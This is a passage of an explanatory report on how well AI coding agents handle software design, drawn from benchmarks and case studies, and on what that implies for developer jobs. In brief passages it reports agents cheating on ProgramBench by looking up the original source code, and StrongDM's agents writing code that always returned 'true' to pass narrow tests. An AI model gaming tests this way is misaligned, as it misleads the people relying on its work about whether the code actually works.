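verbosity = lines that match a wasteful pattern or copy other code / all lines.

The researchers wrote 137 rules for recognising wasteful patterns, such as a variable that the program creates and uses only once.

Erosion rose in 77 percent of the runs and verbosity in 75.5 percent. In one run, Claude Opus 4.7 built a tool for managing computing resources, and its main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. By the end, the function had two nearly identical blocks of code for each of seven options, when one shared function could have handled them all.

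Code written by people also gets worse over time, so the researchers applied the same measures to 473 public Python projects, from hobby programs to major frameworks. They sampled up to 30 changes from each project's history.

| | Agents | Human projects |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.68 | 0.34 |
| Average verbosity | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Growth in erosion per step | 0.0264 | 0.0053 |
| Growth in verbosity per step | 0.0144 | 0.0022 |
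| Share in which erosion rose | 77% | 53% |

The growth rates are the least reliable part of this comparison, because a step for an agent is a whole new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the gap between two sampled changes, which could be large or small. The difference in levels is more reliable. A project's number of user stars, a rough sign of its popularity, made little difference to its scores, and only 18 of the 473 projects were more verbose than the average agent program. One of the 18 was Hugging Face's Transformers, a library for running AI models, which contains a lot of duplication because it keeps a separate implementation for each family of models. A high score on these measures therefore doesn't prove that a program is a failure.

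Orlanski and colleagues also tried asking the agent for better code. One prompt listed bad habits to avoid, such as oversized functions and needless checks, and another told the agent to plan before writing. Both prompts made the initial code cleaner, but in most cases it still degraded about as fast as without them. The prompts also raised the cost per checkpoint by an average of 12.1 percent.

When given the list of bad habits, GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, but its strict score also fell, from 14.8 to 9.2 percent. An agent can evidently write tidier code without making it more correct, and one that writes tidy functions on request may still choose a structure that the next specification makes unsuitable.

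Newer models have hardly changed the picture. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, the leaderboard kept by the company that supports the project, had these results in November 2026:

| Model | Passes all tests so far | Passes the checkpoint's own tests | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 16.3% | 31.6% | 0.56 | 0.16 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 15.3% | 25.5% | 0.79 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
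| GPT-6.1 Sol | 14.8% | 29.1% | 0.70 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 14.3% | 29.6% | 0.70 | 0.35 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 14.3% | 32.1% | 0.66 | 0.38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 13.3% | 27.6% | 0.47 | 0.24 |

GPT-6 Astra solved 32 of the 196 checkpoints and GPT-5.5 solved 29. Astra needed its highest effort setting to reach 32, at $3.87 per checkpoint compared with $1.51 for GPT-5.5. At medium effort, it only equalled GPT-5.5. Astra's code is much less verbose than GPT-5.5's, but its erosion is slightly worse. The leaderboard doesn't yet include GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic claims has strong architectural judgement.

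### Code quality in other people's programs

Counting branches and duplicate lines is a crude way to assess a design. Another benchmark, Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench*, compares an agent's work with that of an experienced developer. Its 100 tasks come from changes people made to twelve public projects, and the instructions are short and informal, like a message from a colleague. The agent's solution must first pass tests of what the program does, then meet several quality standards, such as avoiding bloat, following the project's conventions and comparing acceptably with the expert's solution. Two AI models make that comparison, and Snorkel AI set the pass marks with the help of human reviewers.

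Claude Opus 5.5 leads with 39.3 percent. It reaches 61.8 percent when only correctness counts, so more than a third of its working solutions fall short on quality. GPT-6 Astra scores 36.8 percent, and 60 percent when only correctness counts.

Models have made some progress since the summer. In July, *Senior SWE-Bench gets a promotion* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a three-way tie at 34.7 percent between Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Opus 5 passed the correctness tests on 62.1 percent of tasks, slightly more than Opus 5.5 does now, so the gain from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 was entirely in quality.

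The three tied models had each solved 33 tasks to the required standard. Only 13 tasks were solved by all three, but together the models had solved 55. Someone who could always pick the best of the three solutions would have done much better than any single model. Choosing among finished designs also takes design judgement, but it may be easier, for a person or an AI system, than producing the best design at the first attempt.

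The quality score depends heavily on how Snorkel AI measures it. *Claude Fable 5 takes top spot on Senior SWE-Bench* (Ehrenberg, 2026) reported a score of 15.9 percent for GPT-5.5 in early July. The current leaderboard lists it at 29.5 percent, after Snorkel AI changed the judging, counted more tasks and added more runs and effort settings. A gain of a few points between models is small compared with that change. Every task also starts from a structure that people built, so the benchmark tests an agent's ability to work within a good design more than its ability to create one.

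Snorkel AI also lists LibraryDesignBench, a benchmark in which agents design libraries (collections of code for use in other programs) and other agents have to use them. Opus 5.5 leads with 48.9 percent. Designing a library is closer to architecture, since the designer has to anticipate what its users will need.

### Rebuilding a finished program

*ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret et al., May 2026) gives agents even more freedom over structure. An agent receives a program that it can run but whose code it cannot read, along with its user documentation, and has to write a new program that behaves the same way. The 200 programs range from small text tools to the database SQLite and the video converter FFmpeg. The agent chooses the programming language, the files and their contents. It works without internet access, which matters because in a trial with access, three of the four models looked up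 the original source code or otherwise cheated on at least a fifth of the tasks, according to a panel of AI judges.

The hidden tests, with a median of 770 per program, compare the copy's output with the original's. Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the nine models in the paper, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs. None of the nine passed every test for any program. Within a week of the paper's date, Lieret (2026) announced that GPT-5.5 had fully solved one program, in C at one effort setting and in Python at another. In October, an unofficial mirror of the leaderboard showed 70.5 percent for Claude Opus 5.5. If that figure uses the same 95 percent threshold, it is more than twenty times the best result in the May paper.

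A hidden test may check obscure behaviour that an agent had no reason to try. Yang and colleagues argue that the agent can discover any expected behaviour by running the original program with the same command, and their audit found no tests of undocumented options. But the agent must first think to run that command, and some of the low scores in May probably reflect cases where agents didn't.

Among the solutions that passed at least three quarters of the tests, the median copy had 1,173 lines in 3 files, compared with 3,068 lines in 15 files for the originals. The agents wrote far fewer functions than people had, and made them longer. The copies should be somewhat shorter because they are less complete, but most also put all or most of their code in a few files. ProgramBench doesn't penalize this, because the agent never has to write a second version.

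*MirrorCode*, a similar benchmark by Epoch AI and the research organisation METR, shows what agents can do with more time and money. In *MirrorCode*, Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt a biology program of about 16,000 lines in 14 hours for $251, and the best copies passed all but one of 2,001 tests. Epoch AI believes that an engineer without AI would need between 2 and 17 weeks. On ProgramBench, the same model spent an average of $3.81 per program and usually submitted its work well before it reached any limit. How long the model kept working may explain part of the difference in results. Another possible explanation is that models saw the original programs' code in training, since the programs are public. Epoch AI can't rule this out, but notes that agents also rebuilt several programs whose code they showed no sign of having memorised.

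The same thing is happening outside benchmarks. 404 Media reported in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down* (2026) that hobbyists now use AI to reconstruct the source code of commercial video games, which used to take teams of volunteers years. People have also used AI to write mostly working clones of Adobe and Microsoft Office products. In October the hobbyist site decomp.dev announced that it was closing because AI had broken the community side of the work. The game projects are easier than ProgramBench in one respect, because the hobbyists can examine the machine code inside the finished game, which ProgramBench forbids.

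### Why a fixed target is easier

Both SlopCodeBench and ProgramBench leave the structure to the agent and hide the tests, but they differ in what the agent can find out while it works. In ProgramBench, the agent is copying a finished program, which it can run to check how the copy should behave. If it is unsure how SQLite treats an empty field, it can run SQLite, compare the output with that of its own program, correct its code and try again as often as its budget allows. TechSpot, in *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026), likewise attributes AI's success with games to how easily the result can be checked automatically against the original.

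An agent that extends its own code has no such check on its design. At the first checkpoint of the code-search problem, a version built around Python and a version with separate parts for each language can pass the same tests. The difference appears only when the next specification arrives, after the agent has chosen a design. More attempts and more careful checking help the agent meet the current specification, but they don't show it what the next one will require.

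An agent that copies a program also doesn't have to decide what the program should do. The clones of office programs have menus, file formats and commands that people at Adobe and Microsoft chose over decades. An agent could presumably copy a rival's booking system for twenty clinics, but the owner of a single clinic would still have to decide whether to pay now for the ability to expand.

Much of this foresight, however, is knowing how programs of a certain kind usually change, and AI models have been trained on text about many programs. A model could learn that search tools tend to add support for more languages and that businesses tend to open more branches. Human developers often guess wrong too, and erosion rose in just over half of the human projects. SlopCodeBench shows that agents do badly when they have to build on their own early choices, but it doesn't show how well people would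 do on the same 36 problems, because nobody has reported testing people on them.

### Does poor structure still matter?

The obvious interpretation of these results is that agents still lack design judgement. They can reproduce a system when they can observe its behaviour, but they put code wherever it works for now and let the program's structure get worse. On this view, someone still has to decide how a program's parts should fit together, so the calculation for AI that only writes code applies.

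A rival interpretation is that structure is becoming less important. People divide programs into modules partly to make them easier to read and edit by hand, and an agent that can quickly correct the clinic's 300 scattered requests needs less of that help. If the code becomes too tangled even for an agent, the owner can have it rebuilt using the old program as a fixed target, which is the kind of job agents have been getting much better at. Architecture would then no longer need a person, even if AI never became good at it, and developers would face the falling-demand scenario.

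SlopCodeBench provides some support for this. Orlanski and colleagues checked whether erosion at one checkpoint predicted what happened at the next. Its correlation with the next pass rate was −0.018, which is practically none. (A correlation of 1 or −1 would mean a perfect relation.) Its correlation with the next checkpoint's cost was 0.167, so eroded programs were slightly more expensive to extend. Program length predicted both outcomes better, at −0.212 and 0.502. Within a few checkpoints, then, the erosion that the benchmark measures did little visible harm to correctness. But the measure counts complicated functions, and a program with short, neat functions can still lack the customer identifier.

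Whether a rebuild is worthwhile depends on its cost and how many changes remain. In SlopCodeBench, the average cost per checkpoint rose by a factor of 2.2 from the start of a problem to the end. Suppose that adding a feature to the booking program costs $10 in AI use when the program is new and $22 after it has decayed. If a rebuild costs $250, roughly the price of the biology program, and brings the cost per feature back to $10, it pays for itself after 21 new features. A $25 rebuild would pay for itself after three. In practice, a rebuild would remove only part of the $12 increase, because a program with more features is larger and harder to extend even if it is well built.

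Rebuilding the code doesn't change the clinics' records or their staff's habits, and other programs still connect to the old system. An exact copy also reproduces the old program's mistakes and doesn't help developers decide where to put a feature the original never had. ProgramBench tests a program's output, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a copy could pass every test and still run far more slowly or use far more memory than the original. Easy rewriting therefore weakens the case for careful structure inside a program much more than the case for careful decisions about data and connections.

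### Evidence that would separate the two explanations

The existing benchmarks can't show whether agents have bad design judgement or whether such judgement no longer matters, but fairly simple changes to them could. Researchers could take a program that an agent has built over several checkpoints, have an expert reorganise a copy without changing its behaviour, and give the same agent the same next request for each version. If the expert's version led to more passed tests or much lower costs, structure would still matter for agents' work. If the results were the same, most of what SlopCodeBench measures would be a matter of taste.

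A further experiment would have agents rewrite the program from scratch at every checkpoint, with all the specifications so far and the old program to compare against. The agents in SlopCodeBench could not do this, because at each checkpoint they received only the newest specification and their existing code. They were free to rewrite that code, but the share they changed fell from 97 percent early in a problem to about 30 percent late in it. Nobody knows whether rewriting would have worked better. If it produced more correct programs at a similar cost, the argument that architecture is becoming unimportant would be much stronger.

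Both experiments would need to cover larger programs and longer periods. An agent may be able to read a tangled program of a few thousand lines all at once, but not one of a million lines. The most useful tests would also include live data, so that each version had to keep the records users had entered in the previous one. Companies will eventually supply similar evidence from real products, such as the one OpenAI built with agents writing all the code. If the cost of each new feature stays level for years without people attending to the structure, human architects will seem much less necessary than they do now.

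### How fast the scores are moving

| Benchmark | What the agent must do | Earlier best | Later best |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgramBench | Rebuild a finished program | 3% (May 2026) | 70.5% (October 2026, from a mirror) |
| Senior SWE-Bench | Make a good change to people's code | 34.7% (July 2026) | 39.3% (late 2026) |
| SlopCodeBench | Extend its own code repeatedly | 14.8% (GPT-5.5) | 16.3% (November 2026) |

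Agents have improved fastest on tasks where they can check their work against a fixed target, and slowest where they have to build on their own earlier decisions. SlopCodeBench scores have risen somewhat more when measured over a longer period, from the 9.2 percent scored by Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model. But the strict score could also jump suddenly, because a program counts only if it passes every test. An agent that fails just one or two tests at most checkpoints could score much higher by becoming slightly more careful. Such a jump would be good evidence of reliability, but it would be evidence of design ability only if erosion also fell.

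People who forecast AI progress expect much larger changes soon. The *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published in November 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, reports that all its contributors now expect AI able to replace the best human AI researchers to arrive, probably in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. They put the chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35 and 65 percent. Those tasks would include software architecture, so if the forecasts are right, people's design judgement may remain better than AI's for little more than a year.

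Their main evidence is an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory. Much of that research consists of experiments with measurable results, so agents have a target to check their work against, as they do in ProgramBench. The forecast could therefore be right about research even if agents remain poor at anticipating what a clinic will want in two years. But an AI system that could replace the best researchers could probably also work on the weaknesses that SlopCodeBench exposes, and the small gains of 2026 would then be a poor predictor of gains in 2027.

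## Finding what people still decide when AI writes all the code

Benchmarks start from a task that somebody has already chosen. Real projects also show who chose the task, who set the program's structure and who decided the result was good enough to use. In 2026 several teams described projects in which agents wrote all or nearly all of the code, leaving people mostly with work other than coding.

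### OpenAI's agent-written product

The most detailed account comes from a team at OpenAI that didn't allow itself to write code. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes how the team started with an empty project in late August 2025 and had about a million lines five months later, all written by OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, including the tests and documentation. Three engineers, later seven, directed the work through about 1,500 merged pull requests, and hundreds of OpenAI employees used the product. The team estimates that the work took a tenth of the time it would have taken to write the code by hand, but the estimate is hard to check because nobody built the product by hand for comparison.

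In a later interview, Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than he would have been alone. When Codex failed at a task, the engineers worked out what it lacked, such as a tool, a document or a smaller building block, and had Codex make that first, rather than correcting the code themselves. They also had to write down what they knew. For example, Codex couldn't follow a design they had agreed on in a chat thread until someone put it in the project's files.

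The engineers gave each area of the product the same fixed structure of six layers, from data definitions, through storage and business rules, to what the user sees on the screen. Dependencies between layers may run in only one direction and along a few permitted routes. Functions that every area needs, such as login, come in through a single interface, and the rules forbid everything else. In the clinic's booking program, a rule like this could prevent the 300 scattered requests by stopping the calendar screen from reading the database directly.

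Automatic checks enforce the rules. Most are linters, programs that inspect code without running it. Codex wrote the linters too, and their error messages include instructions for fixing each fault, so Codex sees them as soon as it breaks a rule. Within the rules, Codex has a lot of freedom. For example, the team requires it to check the form of data wherever the data enters the program, but doesn't specify how.

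The code still got worse, because Codex copies patterns that are already in a program, including bad ones. The team used to spend every Friday cleaning up what it called "AI slop" but couldn't keep up with the agents. The engineers then wrote down principles, such as using a shared tool instead of writing another copy of it. Agents now search the code regularly for violations and propose repairs, most of which a person can review in under a minute. According to Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), the agents also use people's verdicts on these repairs in the next round. The cleanup still depends on human judgement, but the team can apply a single judgement to the whole program.

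| Stage | What people did | What Codex did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing work | Set priorities and turned users' feedback into requirements | Reproduced the faults that users reported |
| Structure | Chose the layers and the permitted dependencies | Wrote the checks and, increasingly, proposed new building blocks |
| Code and tests | Described each task | Wrote everything |
| Review | Looked at some changes, mostly after merging | Reviewed, corrected and merged changes |
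| Clean-up | Wrote the principles and approved repairs | Found violations and repaired them |
| Release | Decided when to release and approved a trial run | Wrote the release tools |
| Failures | Decided which new rule would prevent a repeat | Answered alerts and wrote the fixes |

Lopopolo writes that teams usually postpone such strict architecture until they have hundreds of engineers, but that coding agents make it "an early prerequisite". In the interview he said the product consists of about 500 packages, or separate units of code, which is extreme for seven people. Each engineer directs so many agents that the team needs the code boundaries of a much larger team to keep people out of each other's way. On this project, making code easier to produce made strict architecture more necessary, as the rising-demand scenario predicts.

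Five months is a short test, however. Lopopolo says the team doesn't know how the structure of an entirely agent-written system will hold up over years. The clinic's missing customer identifier caused no trouble for two years, so a similar mistake could still be hidden in OpenAI's product.

The work people do has also kept changing. Tessl reports that Lopopolo once spent 50 to 70 percent of his time producing code. By June 2026 he spent roughly 30 percent on difficult restructuring and new product ideas, 30 percent on talking with customers, and 30 percent on scheduling and staffing. Architecture took at most about a third of his time. Tessl also says pull requests per engineer rose from 3.5 to 70 per week, but OpenAI gives the starting figure as 3.5 per day, which fits the total of 1,500 much better. The increase was probably about fourfold rather than twentyfold.

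### Who sets the structure

In September 2026 the programmer Armin Ronacher tried giving agents much less guidance. He asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a version of the Python programming language with new ways to run tasks side by side and to limit where a name is valid (Ronacher 2026, *Astra for Coding*). The model decided how to organise the work, kept its own notes and directed other agents. Ronacher turned it off after 35 hours. It had added a net 75,000 lines of code, but he writes that he got "absolutely nothing of value". In one place he says it used about 4 billion tokens (the units of text that a model processes), and in another about 1 billion, at a cost of about $1,200.

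Many of the problems were structural. Parts of the program referred to each other's functions by their position in a list, as if a clinic's staff had to ask for "number six" instead of the billing department. Ordinary code had begun to depend on a function the agents had written for tests. The plan also became disorganized. Its first tasks were called 1, 2 and 3, but later ones had names like "8b2c2b3".

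The two projects had different goals, models and amounts of supervision, so their results don't show that OpenAI's team succeeded because people set the structure or that Ronacher's run failed because nobody did. Ronacher's agents also started from the existing Python program, which people had organised over decades, so a good structure clearly wasn't enough. His earlier experiments, with older models and usually shorter runs, produced imperfect but understandable software. He suspects that training now rewards models for finishing long tasks and hardly penalises them for bad code. If so, changing the training might fix the problem without bringing back human architects. He also concedes that code he finds bad may suit a program that only agents will ever read, but the run produced nothing useful, which weakens that defence.

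*Specification-first convergence with an AI coding agent* (Abenhaïm, 2026) provides the best evidence that an agent can do architecture. Abenhaïm maintains a program of about 718,000 lines whose code relied throughout on a panel staying open while an AI request ran in it. He wanted users to be able to close the panel and reopen it without losing the work. Because so much code depended on the panel staying open, this was an architectural change, and Abenhaïm thinks it would normally require a rewrite.

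His request described the problem and the behaviour he wanted. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol then worked out the modules, the data types and the order of events:

1. The agent wrote a specification and compared it with the existing code in 14 rounds. These produced about 85 corrections and expanded the planned change from 110 files to 160.
2. It wrote the code from the finished specification.
3. It compared the code with the specification in 17 rounds, making 116 more corrections, and stopped when two rounds in a row found nothing.

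The agent changed 189 files in three days for $2,430. Nobody reviewed the code, and nobody ran the program until the last round was over. The program worked the first time, and Abenhaïm saw no bugs in about thirty later sessions. The agent had built its own fixed target and checked its code against it, which the agents in SlopCodeBench had not been told to do.

A person still contributed some of the structure. The first step in the request was to move the existing display code into a separate, general-purpose module. The agent also works under about 250,000 characters of standing instructions, including hundreds of rules that Abenhaïm added after earlier failures. But he only skimmed the specification, so his part in this design was small.

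Another project shows how the choice of programming language can stop being an architectural decision. Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. Its creator, Sumner, wanted to move it from the language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that a small team would have needed a year. Agents using a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. Sumner writes that the choice of language was "a one-way decision" for such a project until very recently. He still made the main choices himself, which were to change the language, translate everything at once and keep the existing architecture. Willison (2026) reports that by July the Rust version had been running in Anthropic's Claude Code for nearly a month with barely any users noticing, and puts the AI bill at about $165,000.

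Agents have more trouble with decisions about live data. Twill, a hiring marketplace that doesn't sell coding agents, replaced its whole platform in four months with two engineers, one of them part-time. In *Escaping the No-Code Platform by Building a Software Factory*, Cate (2026) credits Claude with making the project affordable but doesn't say it wrote all the code. The engineers had planned to run the old and new systems side by side, but gave this up because the old data was too badly organised for the two systems to share. That made the switch irreversible, even with cheaper code, and the team delayed the launch by about a month, mostly to move and clean the data.

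### Who checks the results

Human review of code is disappearing from many of these projects. In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that agents can serve every purpose of review more cheaply. He considers mandatory human review of agents' code a dead end because people can neither keep up nor provide real assurance. But people who stop reading code still have to decide what counts as evidence that it works.

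In an early 2026 project at Anthropic, sixteen agents running Claude Opus 4.6 built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set the goal and a few features of the design, then left the rest to the agents. One agent had the job of criticising and changing the design. Carlini worked mainly on the tests, because the agents would otherwise solve the wrong problem.

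When the agents tried to compile Linux, all sixteen ran into the same bug and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of the files with GCC, an established compiler, and only the rest with the new one. If Linux then failed, the fault had to involve those remaining files, so each agent could look for a different bug. Dividing the work this way was a human idea, and it required a finished compiler to compare against.

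After two weeks and just under $20,000, the agents had written a 100,000-line compiler that could build a working version of Linux. New features often broke old ones near the end, and the programs it compiled ran less efficiently than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimisations turned off. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults and didn't fully succeed. In *The Claude C Compiler* (Willison, 2026), the compiler expert Chris Lattner reviews the code and concludes that design and stewardship become more important because AI automates implementation. He was judging a February model, however, and Abenhaïm's agent did much more of the design in July.

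StrongDM, a security company, goes furthest in removing people from the code. In *Software Factories And The Agentic Moment*, McCarthy (2026) says that people on its AI team must not write or review code. The team soon found that agents took shortcuts, such as writing code that always returned "true" to pass a narrow test. It responded by writing scenarios that describe what a user is trying to do. It often stores these outside the program to keep them from the agents, and an AI model judges how many runs would satisfy the user. The agents also built imitations of six outside services, including Slack and Google Docs, so that they could run thousands of scenarios an hour without disturbing the real services.

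Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software*, compares this to hiring an aggressive outside testing team. The comparison is apt, but someone must still decide which scenarios matter. StrongDM leaves that to people, who also set the software's purpose and constraints. If those people forget to describe a doctor who works at two clinics, a program can satisfy every scenario and still book that doctor at both clinics at the same time.

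*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a more worrying example. An operator at a US healthcare practice, who had no software training, used agents to build a platform for scheduling, payroll and notes. She approved each plan, tried each change in a private copy and decided what went into use. This worked well for anything she could see on a screen.

It worked badly for the rest. Several monitors confirmed that backup steps had happened, but not that anyone could restore the data from the backup. One audit stopped running and raised no alarm. A report calculated its pass rate only from the checks that returned a result, so if seven of ten checks passed and three never ran, it would show 100 percent. In the worst incident, a monitor mistook legitimate long-running work for a failure and kept trying to repair it, which disrupted the practice.

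The operator learned to test her checks by recreating a fault and confirming that the right check failed. Ferris and Bonilla compared her checks with four public lists of security requirements that she had not used, and her checks covered 69 of the 84 items. She had reinvented a good deal of professional practice without reading the code. But the faults in the backups and audits were the kind that an experienced developer would probably have looked for from the start.

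### Who chooses what to build and who answers for it

When agents can build almost anything, people have more requests to turn down. During Twill's rebuild, Cate rejected every feature request, over the chief executive's objections, because replacement systems often fail when their scope keeps growing. People also have to work out what they want built. Lopopolo found that Codex could not turn an idea for a new product into a usable prototype in one attempt, and he often discovered what he had left out only by watching the agent go wrong. Better models may ask about such gaps in advance, but the answers will still depend on what people want.

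These choices don't necessarily require a developer. The healthcare operator knew her practice's schedules and payroll better than a hired programmer would have, and Twill's chief executive could also have decided which features to postpone. Cate's contribution was the experience to predict what each extra feature would cost, but an AI system could supply that knowledge too.

Responsibility for failures is harder to hand over. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* (2026) argues that software no person writes or reviews inverts the usual way of assigning responsibility, and that existing regulation isn't ready for this. An agent can find and repair a fault, but it can't compensate a patient or lose a licence. OpenAI's team kept a person in charge of releases, and the healthcare operator herself controlled both releases and the agents' access to patient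 data.

A program that works may still be far from one that a company can safely answer for. In June 2026 six engineers at the warehouse company Element Logic used agents to rebuild the core of its platform in four days. *Six Engineers, Three Days, a Working Platform* (Software Architecture Gathering, 2026), the description of a talk about the project, says the talk covers what agents got impressively right, and lists readiness for real use, architectural shortcuts taken at speed and control of data among the problems. Carlini expressed similar unease about programmers deploying software they have never personally verified.

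### Companies that report on their own agents

OpenAI sells Codex, Anthropic sells Claude and employs both Carlini and Sumner, and Abenhaïm's company sells the agent he tested. In *Harness Engineering*, Böckeler (2026) points out that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. Böckeler adds that Lopopolo explains how the team keeps the code tidy but says too little about verifying what the product does. That criticism is only partly fair, since Codex operates the product to test its changes and a person approves a trial run before each release. But Lopopolo gives no defect rates, so outsiders can't tell how well these checks work.

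These companies do publish failures. Lopopolo describes the slow start and the lost Fridays, McCarthy describes agents that gamed their tests, and Carlini lists many faults that he couldn't fix. This makes their accounts somewhat more credible, because a pure advertisement would have left these failures out. However, OpenAI and StrongDM mostly describe problems that the teams say they later solved. A company has little reason to write about a project it abandoned, and Ronacher's failed run is public largely because he was criticising the model.

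Some claims are also much easier to check than others. Anyone can download Carlini's compiler, and the Bun translation runs in a product with many users. Abenhaïm published over 1,500 pages of logs and specification, though not the program's code. No such evidence supports the claim that OpenAI's product took a tenth of the usual time. The accounts are therefore better evidence of what agents can build than of how much human work they save.

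Independent cases support the general pattern, but not the figures. Twill and the healthcare practice both kept people in charge of the software's purpose and release. For *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026), researchers had Codex write almost all of a small agent, yet they still needed considerable effort to reorganise its 1,471 lines of code. But they wanted a program simple enough for teaching, which is a stricter standard than most businesses have.

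### What would remain if AI designed everything

| Remaining work | Is it architecture? | Would it survive if AI did all the design? | Does it take a developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing what to build | Only where the choice fixes data or connections for years | Yes, since it depends on what people want | Often not |
| Setting structure | Yes | No | Yes, for now |
| Checking results | Partly, when it means deciding what the program must guarantee | In part, as people must still accept the result | Yes, for faults that users can't see |
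| Answering for failures | No | Yes, unless the law changes | Only if the person must understand the cause |

People would therefore still make choices and answer for them after AI takes over architecture, but this is the work that people outside software can most easily do. A clinic's owner already chooses equipment and answers to patients without being an engineer. The rising-demand scenario holds only if the remaining human work takes many hours and requires a developer's skill.

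In the worked example with an elasticity of 1.5, total human work fell by almost half if people did only 1 unit of work per program, but rose if they did 5. Checking the program and taking responsibility for it could account for the difference between 1 and 5 units. The healthcare case suggests that 1 unit is too low where failures are serious, though it may be too high for a throwaway script.

If people spent a tenth of the usual time on the product, as OpenAI estimates, the human share h is roughly 0.1. StrongDM recommends spending at least $1,000 a day on AI for each engineer. If the AI and the engineer each cost $1,000 a day, AI costs as much as the remaining human work, and the price p is 0.2. The break-even elasticity is then ln(10) / ln(5) = 1.43, about midway between the earlier values of 1.16 for AI that only codes and 1.73 for AI that also does the architecture.

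The later fourfold rise in pull requests could push the break-even elasticity higher. If it meant four times as much useful software for the same human time, with the AI cost of each program unchanged, h would fall to 0.025 and p to 0.125, and the break-even elasticity would rise to 1.77. But pull requests are a poor measure of useful software, and agents can produce many that nobody needs.

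## Measuring whether cheaper code becomes more software in use

Companies tend to describe their agents' output by counting code changes. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, cites the payments company Stripe, whose agents produce more than 1,300 merged pull requests a week containing no human-written code. It also warns that a rise in merged pull requests shows the volume of output, not productivity. The rising-demand scenario depends on more software being used, so a test of it has to track whether the code reaches users.

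### From a line of code to a program in use

Developers write lines of code in files and save each set of related changes as a commit. One or more commits make up a pull request. From time to time the project publishes a numbered version, called a release. People then have to find the release, install it and keep using it.

Any of these counts can rise while the next one stays flat. Suppose an agent adds online payment to the clinic's booking program in 3,000 lines, 40 commits and 4 pull requests, and the clinic gets one new release. A more verbose agent might need 6,000 lines for the same feature. If the patients keep paying at the desk, the amount of software in use hasn't changed.

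The Craft suite, a set of free programs that imitate Photoshop, Word, AutoCAD and nine other commercial products, is a real example on a much larger scale. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, counted 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code in its first twelve days of public development, most of it with credited help from AI. The project's plans describe all twelve programs as early test versions and rate them a median of 50 percent ready for real work. Its files had more than four million downloads, but that count includes automatic updates and supplementary files, so it doesn't show how many people use the programs.

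### What more than 100,000 developers produced

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) provides the best evidence on the whole chain. It combines public GitHub records with Microsoft's confidential data on who uses its coding tools to study more than 100,000 developers who adopted one of three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. An interactive agent edits and runs code while the developer watches. An autonomous agent takes a whole task and returns a pull request.

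Demirer and colleagues matched each adopter with a developer from exactly one year earlier who had opened a pull request on the corresponding day and had a similar record of activity over the previous twelve weeks. Comparing adopters with everyone else would have been misleading, because people tend to try a new tool when they have a lot of work, and many apparent non-adopters use AI privately. They then compared each person's output with that person's own earlier average. The figures below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the first burst of experimenting was over.

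| What they counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three, as a multiple of the old level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 |
| Files | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | none possible | 1.3 |

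Together the tools raised commits by about 180 percent, projects by 50 percent and releases by 30 percent. The gain in lines of code was more than fifty times the gain in releases.

To check the matching, the researchers applied it to two products without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro, a paid account, were more active only briefly. Developers who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging programs, had a lasting increase in commits of about 23 percent, and Docker may have caused some of that gain. The 109 percent gain for interactive agents is far larger, so the timing of adoption can't explain most of it.

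However, the headline totals are sums of separate estimates. The autocomplete estimate comes from people who adopted it in 2022 and the agent estimate from people who adopted agents in 2025, so nobody tracked one group of developers from using no AI to using all three tools. The averages also count every developer equally. With interactive agents, the least active quarter raised their commits by 217 percent and the most active quarter by 62 percent. Since the active developers do most of the work, total output grew by less than the average.

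The figure for releases is the least reliable. It covers only developers who had published a release in the weeks before they adopted the tool, so it leaves out anyone who published a first program because of AI. For Claude Code, it covers 2,800 of about 17,000 people. The gain also varies by product, from 29 percent for Claude Code to practically nothing for GitHub's interactive agent and OpenAI's Codex. Many website owners update their sites without ever publishing a numbered release.

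The tools in the study are also old. Its agent users adopted agents in 2025, and the gain in commits among early Claude Code users rose sharply after Anthropic released Opus 4.5 that November. Demirer and colleagues expect the gap between code and releases to narrow as agents take on later stages of development.

The choice of measure can greatly change a forecast of jobs, because the basic rule for the number of developers, g^(e−1), requires a productivity figure, and each row of the study gives a different one.

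| Measure used for productivity | Rise (g) | Developers needed if elasticity is 0.5 | Developers needed if elasticity is 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 0.24 times | 4.2 times |
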